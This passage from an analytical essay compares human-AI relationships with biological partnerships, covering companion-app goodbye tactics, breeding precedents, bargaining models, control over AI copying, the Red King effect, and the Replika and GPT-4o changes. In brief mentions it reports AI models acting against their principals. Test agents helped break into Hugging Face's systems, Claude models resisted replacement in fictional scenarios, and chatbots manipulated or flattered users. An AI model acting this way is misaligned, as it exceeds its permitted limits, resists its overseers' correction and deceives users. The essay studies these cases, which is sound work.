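This argument is strongest when the buyer can check the work and has much to lose. A bank will not connect an assistant to its accounts if the assistant sometimes invents transactions, so the developer of such an assistant would lose a large contract. A person seeking company is less able to check the assistant and has far less bargaining power. Sycophancy, which Boudry mentions, also counts partly against his argument, because consumers can press companies for a trait that does them no good.

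The second experiment in the table offers better evidence that users restrain companies. Replies in which the chatbot described grabbing the user or pleaded with them made people much more inclined to stop using the app, to warn others about it and to think that its maker deserved to be sued. Companies that make AI companions do face legal disputes, and De Freitas and colleagues mention cases involving Character.ai and Chai. A sensible company would remove such replies even if it cared only about money.

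The hint that there was one more thing to say kept people longest. They rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but were no more inclined to leave the app, complain, or hold its maker liable. Pressure from users would therefore tend to remove the crude tactics and leave the effective one. These ratings come from people reading about an invented app, and real users might react more strongly to the hundredth hint than to the first.

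Recognising manipulation helps people resist it to some extent. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, reports that people who perceived an intent to manipulate were less likely to stay because they were curious. But companies have a reason to disguise a tactic that works best on people who don't recognise it.

Regulators can act against tactics that users tolerate. The audit needed 1,200 short conversations and two careful readers, so a public agency could afford to repeat it every few months. Repeat audits would catch subtle tactics like the hint as easily as overt ones like the grab, because the readers classify replies and don't rely on complaints. The agency would have to decide which tactics count as manipulation, and companies would then have a reason to look for tactics it hadn't listed.

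The wellbeing app shows that a company can sell companionship without these replies. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, which has a duty to a public purpose as well as to its owners, and it had no paid extras when the researchers tested it. One app is not enough to tell whether its legal status, the purpose of the product or the lack of extras explains the absence of these replies.

### Hybrid seed

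Agriculture offers closer precedents than wild mutualism because businesses have long controlled the reproduction of some farmed organisms. To produce hybrid corn, for example, a seed company inbreeds two lines of corn for several generations and crosses them. The resulting plants are vigorous and uniform, but their own seeds grow into uneven plants that yield less. Farmers who want the same performance must buy new seed each year, and the company keeps the parent lines.

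A subscriber to an AI service is in a similar position, receiving the output but never the weights, while the company decides which models to copy. Open-weight models are more like older varieties of corn, which farmers can replant from saved seed.

Hybrid seed has mostly been a good bargain for farmers who buy it, which shows that people can benefit from an organism whose reproduction they don't control. Farmers have the advantage of a reliable test, because they can weigh the crop at harvest and compare it with a neighbour's. A company that sells bad seed loses customers the next spring.

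Hybrid corn also provides an example of a trait that spread because it suited the seller. To make hybrid seed, workers had to remove the pollen-bearing tassels from one of the parent lines. Seed companies saved that labour by breeding from a type of corn that produced no fertile pollen, and by 1970 most American corn carried the trait. Farmers had no reason to object until a fungus appeared to which this corn was especially vulnerable, and they lost about 15% of the national crop that year. The plants shared this weakness, as copies of an AI model share theirs, and farmers had not seen it in earlier harvests, although those were a good test of yield.

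The comparison breaks down because an AI assistant can persuade the person who judges it, while a corn plant can't influence the farmer who weighs its harvest. Companion apps produce nothing like a harvest to weigh, so users may have only their feelings about a conversation to judge by, and the conversation can change those feelings.

### Dogs bred for buyers

Breeders of pedigree dogs choose which animals mate, and buyers often choose puppies by appearance. French bulldogs became extremely popular even though their flat faces leave many of them struggling to breathe. Buyers see an appealing puppy at the sale and pay the vet's bills later.

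Dog breeding resembles the companion apps more closely than corn does. A breeder's income depends on what attracts buyers when they choose a dog, so the traits that attract them get copied even if they cause trouble later, whether or not anyone intends it. A dog's health affects how many descendants it has only as far as buyers and breeders care about it.

In dog breeding, however, most of the suffering falls on the dog, and the buyer may be happy. With a companion app, the user may suffer, and it is uncertain whether the AI can. Dog breeding is also spread across thousands of small breeders, which limits the damage any one can do, whereas a company that changes a popular model affects millions of people at once.

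Müller and colleagues suggest another precedent by asking who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry quotes the question and replies that calling such plants manipulative adds nothing, since the purposes involved are all human. He is right that the plant has no purpose. But growers did spread the plants that had the strongest hold on customers, and learning that the purpose was the grower's doesn't help a customer who wants to use less.

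### Who controls the scarce input

In all these cases the user depends on a company, and the company can't survive without its users. Mohseni shows why being needed in this way may still give any one supplier little power. Suppose an AI, or the company that runs it, can't work without people to check its output, and two groups of workers can do the checking equally well. Each group had a payoff of 0.63 before AI and would be left with 0.32 without an agreement. If one group asks for 0.5, the other can ask for 0.45 and still do better than 0.32. They undercut each other until both ask for 0.32. The winning group ends up with about half of what it had before AI, even if the AI could produce nothing without checkers.

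The result depends on the buyer needing only one group. If each could do only half the checking, the buyer would need both, and neither would have a reason to lower its price. The groups could also refuse to undercut each other, as union members do. Mohseni concludes that leverage belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. Individual users have little leverage because a company can replace any one of them, but millions acting together would control the company's income.

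The same logic can favour users. When several companies offer equally good assistants, the companies are replaceable, and competition pushes their prices down towards cost. How the gains are divided depends on which side is scarcer. At present the scarce inputs include advanced chips, data centres and electricity, and few users own any of them.

Mohseni works through an example in which 5% of the population controls the computing that AI depends on. Even if the AI cares nothing for people, this elite stays above its pre-AI baseline until the AI's independence θ reaches 0.92. To stay above theirs, everyone else needs the AI's degree of care α to be 0.81 at θ = 0.5 and 0.96 at θ = 0.9. The gap arises because Mohseni gives the rest of the population less than half the elite's bargaining power and assumes they lose 80% of their earlier payoff if bargaining fails, against 20% for the elite. If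 he gives them the elite's figures, they need no care from the AI at θ = 0.5. The example assumes unequal power and works out its consequences, so it does not prove that control of chips creates that inequality. Competition among replaceable suppliers is one reason to expect that it does.

Mohseni uses α for how much an AI's controllers care about everyone else when the AI is only a tool. He compares these controllers with governments funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to their citizens because they don't need their taxes.

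### Central control over copying

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's main recommendation is centralised human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete", according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's press release for their paper. They argue that anything less would favour the systems best at escaping control. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing affordable measures against serious or irreversible damage.

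The argument is strong for AI that can copy itself with variations. Companies already lack full control over their own systems. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents helped break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that agents under test can act well outside the limits their makers set, though these agents did not escape and reproduce independently.

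Mohseni's result shows a drawback of the recommendation. Central control over copying would let humans keep leverage over AI, but the controller would hold that leverage. Such control would be the kind of scarce input that an elite could use to its own advantage, and a person who disliked the approved systems would have no rival company to go to. Concentrated power over everyone's AI could also be as hard to reverse as a feral population of programs, so precaution applies here too. Mohseni advises treating control of computing as a question of who benefits as well as of safety.

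The two concerns conflict less if the control is narrow. A government could ban the release of agents that copy themselves and still let many companies compete to offer assistants whose copies the companies manage. Boudry supports a ban of this kind. Open weights would remain a problem, because the ban can't be complete while thousands of people hold models that they could turn into self-copying agents. To decide where strict control should begin, Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines the whole system around a model instead of only the model's abilities.

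Lo and Zhao add a reason not to rely on control alone, whoever holds it. AI that people have kept aligned by restricting copies may not stay aligned once the restrictions end. Suppose that helping people reduces a lineage's growth by 5% in each AI generation, that large failures are rare and that people reward AI systems whether or not they help. If two lineages start at the same size, the one that always helps will be about 8% as large as the one that never does after 50 AI generations, which fit into a single human generation in Lo and Zhao's model. If people were already rewarding helpful systems accurately when control ended, selection would continue to favour some help. If they learned to do so only later, the helpful lineages would have to recover from whatever small share remained.

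## Partners that can be changed or withdrawn overnight

A company that decides which models to copy can also change a model people already use, and the change can reach every user on the same day. Someone who opens a chatbot on Monday may be talking to a different system from the one that answered on Friday, even though the name, app and saved conversations are the same.

### How a deployed system changes

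Companies change deployed systems in several ways, and users usually see only that the replies read differently. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 10 February 2026 the company updated GPT-5.2 Instant to improve the style and quality of its replies. The model kept its name, and the update applied to both ChatGPT and the API, which other firms use to build on OpenAI's models.

| Change | What the company does | Can the company undo it? | Can a user refuse it? |
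|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Puts a model with different weights behind the same app | Yes, if it keeps the old weights | Only if the app still offers the old model |
| Further training | Adjusts the existing weights | Yes, if it saved the earlier version | Rarely in an app; developers can sometimes stay on a dated version |
| New instructions | Edits the hidden text that the model receives before each conversation | Yes, in minutes | No, though users can add instructions of their own |
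| New filters | Adds software that blocks some replies or sends a message to another model | Yes | Usually not |
| Retirement | Stops running the model | Yes, unless it deletes the weights | Only if the user has a copy of the weights |

How long a user can keep an old model depends partly on the kind of customer they are. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that large organisations move to the newest models automatically but can switch some older ones back on for a limited period. On 11 March 2026, about four months after releasing its GPT-5.1 models, OpenAI retired them from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still use them through the API, and the company promised notice before ending API access. An ordinary subscriber who wanted GPT-5.1 would have had to learn to use the API.

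### Coevolution at two speeds

Biological partners also change, but through coevolution, which *Should we hail the Red King* describes as reciprocal evolutionary change between interacting species. If the tunnel into a fig became narrower over many generations, wasps with flatter heads would leave more daughters, and the wasps would come to fit the new tunnel. Each step is small, so the other species has time to respond before the next one.

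Lo and Zhao estimate that there are 25 to 120 AI generations for every human generation. They assume that a cycle of training and deployment lasts three months to a year and that a human generation lasts 25 to 30 years. The low end comes from one-year cycles over 25 years, and the high end from three-month cycles over 30 years.

A gap of that size is not unusual in nature. Fig trees can live for decades, while fig wasps go from egg to adult in weeks or months, and the partnership has lasted for tens of millions of years. The human-AI case differs more in how much can change in one generation. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion paper by Lo and Zhao, compares three ways for AI systems to adapt: Darwinian selection among variants, Lamarckian learning that passes to later versions, and a third process that adds a deliberate search for improvements. If learning is fast enough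 relative to selection, the third process needs the fewest generations on average to reach a demanding target, and selection alone needs the most.

The figure also measures people by genetic change, the slowest way they adapt. People can learn a new tool in weeks, and a school can rewrite its homework rules within a year. Laws take longer, and an AI lineage could go through several generations while a parliament debates a single law. Genetic change hardly matters over such short periods, so the useful comparison is between the speed of AI change and the speeds at which people form habits, train for jobs and make laws.

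### The Red King effect

When species are in conflict, as a parasite and its host are, biologists expect the faster-evolving one to gain. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who must run to stay in the same place. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) found that in a mutualism, the slower-evolving species is likely to get the larger share of the benefits.

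The University of Washington's *In mutually beneficial relationship, slowest-evolving species gains upper hand* (2002) illustrates the idea with ants that protect caterpillars from parasites in return for a sugary secretion. When some ants evolve to look for food elsewhere, caterpillars that offer more do better, but if the ants stay, they eventually evolve to accept less. Bergstrom said that fast-evolving species "give in more to pressure" than slow ones.

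The model behind this is a game in which each individual is either generous or selfish. In the version given by *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2013), each partner gains 2 if at least one of them is generous. A lone generous partner loses 1, and two generous partners share that loss.

| Payoff to an individual | Partner is generous | Partner is selfish |
|---|---|---|
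| Individual is generous | 1.5 | 1 |
| Individual is selfish | 2 | 0 |

If a share *y* of the other species is generous, a generous individual can expect a payoff of 1 + 0.5*y* and a selfish one 2*y*, so selfishness does better only when *y* is above two thirds. Each species shifts towards whichever behaviour is doing better, until one species is entirely selfish and gets 2 from each encounter, while the other is entirely generous and gets 1.

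Suppose that at first 40% of each species is generous. Generous members then do better than selfish ones in both species, so generosity spreads in both, but the faster-evolving species passes two thirds first. Selfish members of the slower species then do better, so that species turns selfish and leaves the faster one to do all the work. If the speeds differ extremely, the slower species benefits more whenever less than two thirds of it was generous at the start. If all starting points are equally likely, that happens two thirds of the time, whereas at equal speeds each species would benefit more half the time. With an eightfold difference in speed, Gokhale and Traulsen likewise find that most starting points favour the slower species.

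The slower species' advantage depends heavily on the details of the game. In *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*, Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) point out that it requires two generous partners to get more than 1 each. If they get less, the faster species has the advantage in Bergstrom and Lachmann's model. Veller and colleagues also separated the factors that can make a species evolve faster. With a payoff of 1.5 for mutual generosity, a longer generation time helped a species over the first 50 generations but made almost no difference over thousands.

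The number of partners also matters. When Gokhale and Traulsen replaced pairs with groups of 20, in which one generous member could still supply the benefit, the threshold fell from two thirds to about 6%, and the faster species came out ahead from most starting points. If each member of the faster species deals with two members of the slower one, the threshold is 44%. An AI model that serves millions of people is closer to these cases than to a game between pairs. Gao, Li and Wang found in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* (2015) that rewards for cooperation can also shift the advantage from one side to the other.

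Even where the payoffs are right, the effect assumes that neither partner looks ahead, and this fails when one partner changes by design. In the game, the faster species gives way because the members that give way do better at that moment, even though their descendants end up with the worse deal. In a companion chapter, Bergstrom and Lachmann argue that the slower species has the advantage because slow evolution keeps it from changing course quickly, which lets it commit to threats. But a company can change its model every month without giving way on prices or data policy, because its managers can foresee that users will adjust if the company waits.

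Users may even give in sooner than companies do. If a company adds advertisements to an assistant and most people get used to them within a few weeks, the company never faces enough pressure to remove them. Law is a better candidate for the Red King's role. A company that wants to sell in a country has to fit its product to a statute that will probably be the same next year, and the requirement is credible because the legislature is slow to change it. But a company can also redesign its product so that the statute no longer covers it, and then its speed is an advantage.

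When interests conflict, the side that changes faster has an advantage, as Veller and colleagues found for every kind of antagonistic relationship they modelled. A companion app can try a new way of delaying goodbyes each week, while its users may take months to recognise the previous one. *From friend to foe and back* models species that can move between mutualism and antagonism, and suggests that their relative speeds of change can also determine which relationship a pair ends up in. In that model, the speeds change which starting points lead to each outcome, but not which outcomes are possible.

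### Replika's update

The best-studied case of a sudden change in an AI partner is Replika, a companion app that let paying subscribers engage in erotic role-play with their companions. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company had 20 days to comply or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), the company responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic role-play for all users worldwide. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version.

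De Freitas and colleagues compared 12,793 posts written on Reddit's Replika forums before and after the update, in January and February 2023. The forums went from about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day to about 141 negative and 60 positive. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 (from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts), and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. The researchers found no similar shift in the same weeks of 2022 or around a different Replika update in June 2023.

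The posts are good evidence that many users were distressed, but weaker evidence of how many, because unhappy people have more reason to post and the study did not follow individuals over time. Software sorted the posts by emotion. Two of the researchers read 100 posts it had labelled as sad and found that 65 expressed sadness explicitly and 40 connected it to losing the companion.

In two experiments, De Freitas and colleagues asked AI companion users to imagine an update to their companion and then rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they would mourn the original.

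| Imagined update | Average mourning |
|---|---|
| **First experiment (320 people)** | |
| No change | 8 |
| No change, but the company offers a way back to the old version | 16 |
| The companion turns cold | 51 |
| The companion turns cold, but the company offers a way back | 39 |
| **Second experiment (302 people)** | |
| No change | 14 |
| The companion understands language much better | 21 |
| The companion can love hundreds of other users at the same time | 40 |

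The option to return to the earlier version reduced mourning, but mourning remained far higher than when nothing had changed. Offering that option when nothing had changed made people slightly uneasy, perhaps because it led them to suspect a hidden difference. Improvements also caused some mourning, even though participants agreed that the new versions were more capable. Participants were reacting to imagined updates and knew that their real companions had not changed.

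A companion that becomes colder can still be a mutualist if its user is better off with it than without it. But people who lose a companion may be worse off than if they had never installed the app, because they grieve for it. The forum data cannot show how often that happens. If it is common, a company can push its users below their no-interaction baseline just by withdrawing the product, and the threat of doing so gives it some of the bargaining power that Mohseni describes.

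### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI made a similar change to a general-purpose chatbot used by far more people. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, intending the one new system to replace several older models. Users objected strongly, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers the same month. According to OpenAI (2026), some subscribers had said they needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to newer models and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. In the same notice, dated 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept it inside their customised chatbots until 3 April, and it remained available through the API at that point.

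OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because of low usage, with only 0.1% of users choosing it on any given day (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). If 500 million people use ChatGPT in a day, that is 500,000 people. The figure understates how many people wanted the model, because users on the free plan could not select it.

Researchers disagree about what users lost. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) draws on work about attachment to companion apps and treats the protest as grief rather than a reasoned judgement that the new model was less capable. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts (27%). Many other posts came from people who had learned the model's quirks and how to prompt it, and had built their working routines around its replies. Paying customers complained that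 they had lost the right to choose their own tools. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similarly mixed reactions from Japanese and English speakers, including one who had cried all morning and others who only wanted the old model back as an option.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some users objected that OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour through routing, system settings and safety mechanisms while it was still available. Others objected to the notice period and to replacements that were not ready.

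These samples consist of people who cared enough to post, so they can't show how most users felt. But they show that when a partner changes, companion users can lose a relationship and professionals can lose the time they spent learning to work with the system. Suppose it takes 20 hours to learn a model's habits and this saves one hour a week. The user would need 20 weeks to recover that time, but GPT-5.1 lasted only about 17 weeks in ChatGPT. Much of what a user learns carries over to the next model, but people who expect frequent replacements still have less reason to learn any one system well, so both sides gain less from the partnership.

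*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes research on 30 disruptions at AI companion services. Reddit posts immediately afterwards contained more signs of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thinking, and several of these signs were worse where users had less help with the transition. That is a reason for companies to give users notice and support even when the new system is better.

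### Cicadas and corals

Hosts in nature also sometimes replace a partner. Cicadas live on plant sap, which has too few essential amino acids, and bacteria inside their bodies make the missing ones. Mothers pass the bacteria on in their eggs. One of these bacteria, *Hodgkinia*, has lost most of its genes since it began living in cicadas. In more than half of the Japanese cicada species that biologists have examined, a yeast-like fungus has replaced it. The fungus's closest relatives are parasites that kill cicadas.

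Cicadas show that even an ancient, inherited partner can be replaced, and that the replacement can come from a lineage of enemies. But the change could spread only through cicadas that survived it. An insect without its amino acids would die, so the fungus had to do the bacterium's job adequately from the start. OpenAI, by contrast, could replace GPT-4o for everyone at once, including people for whom GPT-5 was worse.

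Corals can change partners within their own lifetimes, which is closer to the speed at which AI partners can change. When the sea gets too warm, many corals lose the algae that feed them and turn white. Some survivors recover with a larger share of heat-tolerant algae, usually types that already lived in them in small numbers. The new mixture can help them survive another degree or so of warming, though these algae often supply less food and the coral may grow more slowly.

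A coral changes its algae in response to its own condition, whereas a company replaces a user's model because of its costs, legal risks and product plans, and may do so while the user is doing well with the old one. Coral colonies also change separately, so some keep their old algae while their neighbours switch. When a company replaces a model for everyone, it can't compare how users would have done with the old one unless it deliberately keeps a group on it.

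Corals may have some control over their faster-evolving algae. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses* applies the Red King effect to this relationship and suggests that the slowly evolving coral keeps favouring generous algae, so selfish variants evolve back towards generosity. It notes that the idea may need revising because one colony holds a great many algal cells.

### Repairing a partner

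Sudden change also makes it possible to fix a bad partner within days, which no natural host can do. A soybean can starve its bacteria and a coral can expel its algae, but neither can quickly make them better partners. The *Wolbachia* in Californian flies took roughly 200 fly generations to become helpful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o within days, for every user at once.

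That speed helps only after somebody has found the fault, and it also let the flattering version reach the public overnight. A faulty symbiont usually spreads gradually, so resistant hosts have time to become more common, but users get no such time with a faulty update. Releasing each update to a small share of users first would limit the damage and still allow quick withdrawal.

The case for acting overnight applies to changes that stop a harm. It fits the April 2025 withdrawal well, but it fits Replika's update only in part, because the regulator's complaint was about minors and the company removed the feature for adults too. It does not apply to GPT-4o's final retirement, which OpenAI attributed to low usage. Waiting a few more months would have required OpenAI to keep running a little-used model, but it would have given people time to move their work or get used to the loss.

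However, a rule that let users keep any model indefinitely would keep the most persuasive models in use longest. The Decoder describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style, and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT about six months longer because users protested. If protest reliably keeps such models running, the ability to attract attachment becomes a trait that helps a lineage last, whether or not the attachment is good for users. A fixed notice period for every retirement would avoid this because it would not depend on how upset people were.

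In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also said that it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed about future models, without promising to act on them. Its reasons were that some users value a particular model, that researchers can learn from old ones, and that models might have preferences or welfare that retirement affects. It also hoped that a less final retirement would give models less cause to act against their developers' wishes, as some Claude models had done in fictional test scenarios when they faced replacement.

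Preserving the weights keeps retirement reversible, much as a seed bank keeps a crop variety that nobody plants. Storing weights costs very little compared with running a model for the public, so other companies could make the same promise. The promise does less for users, because Anthropic did not commit to keeping old models available. Weights alone would also not bring back a companion like Replika's, whose behaviour depended on its filters, its instructions and what it had stored about each user.
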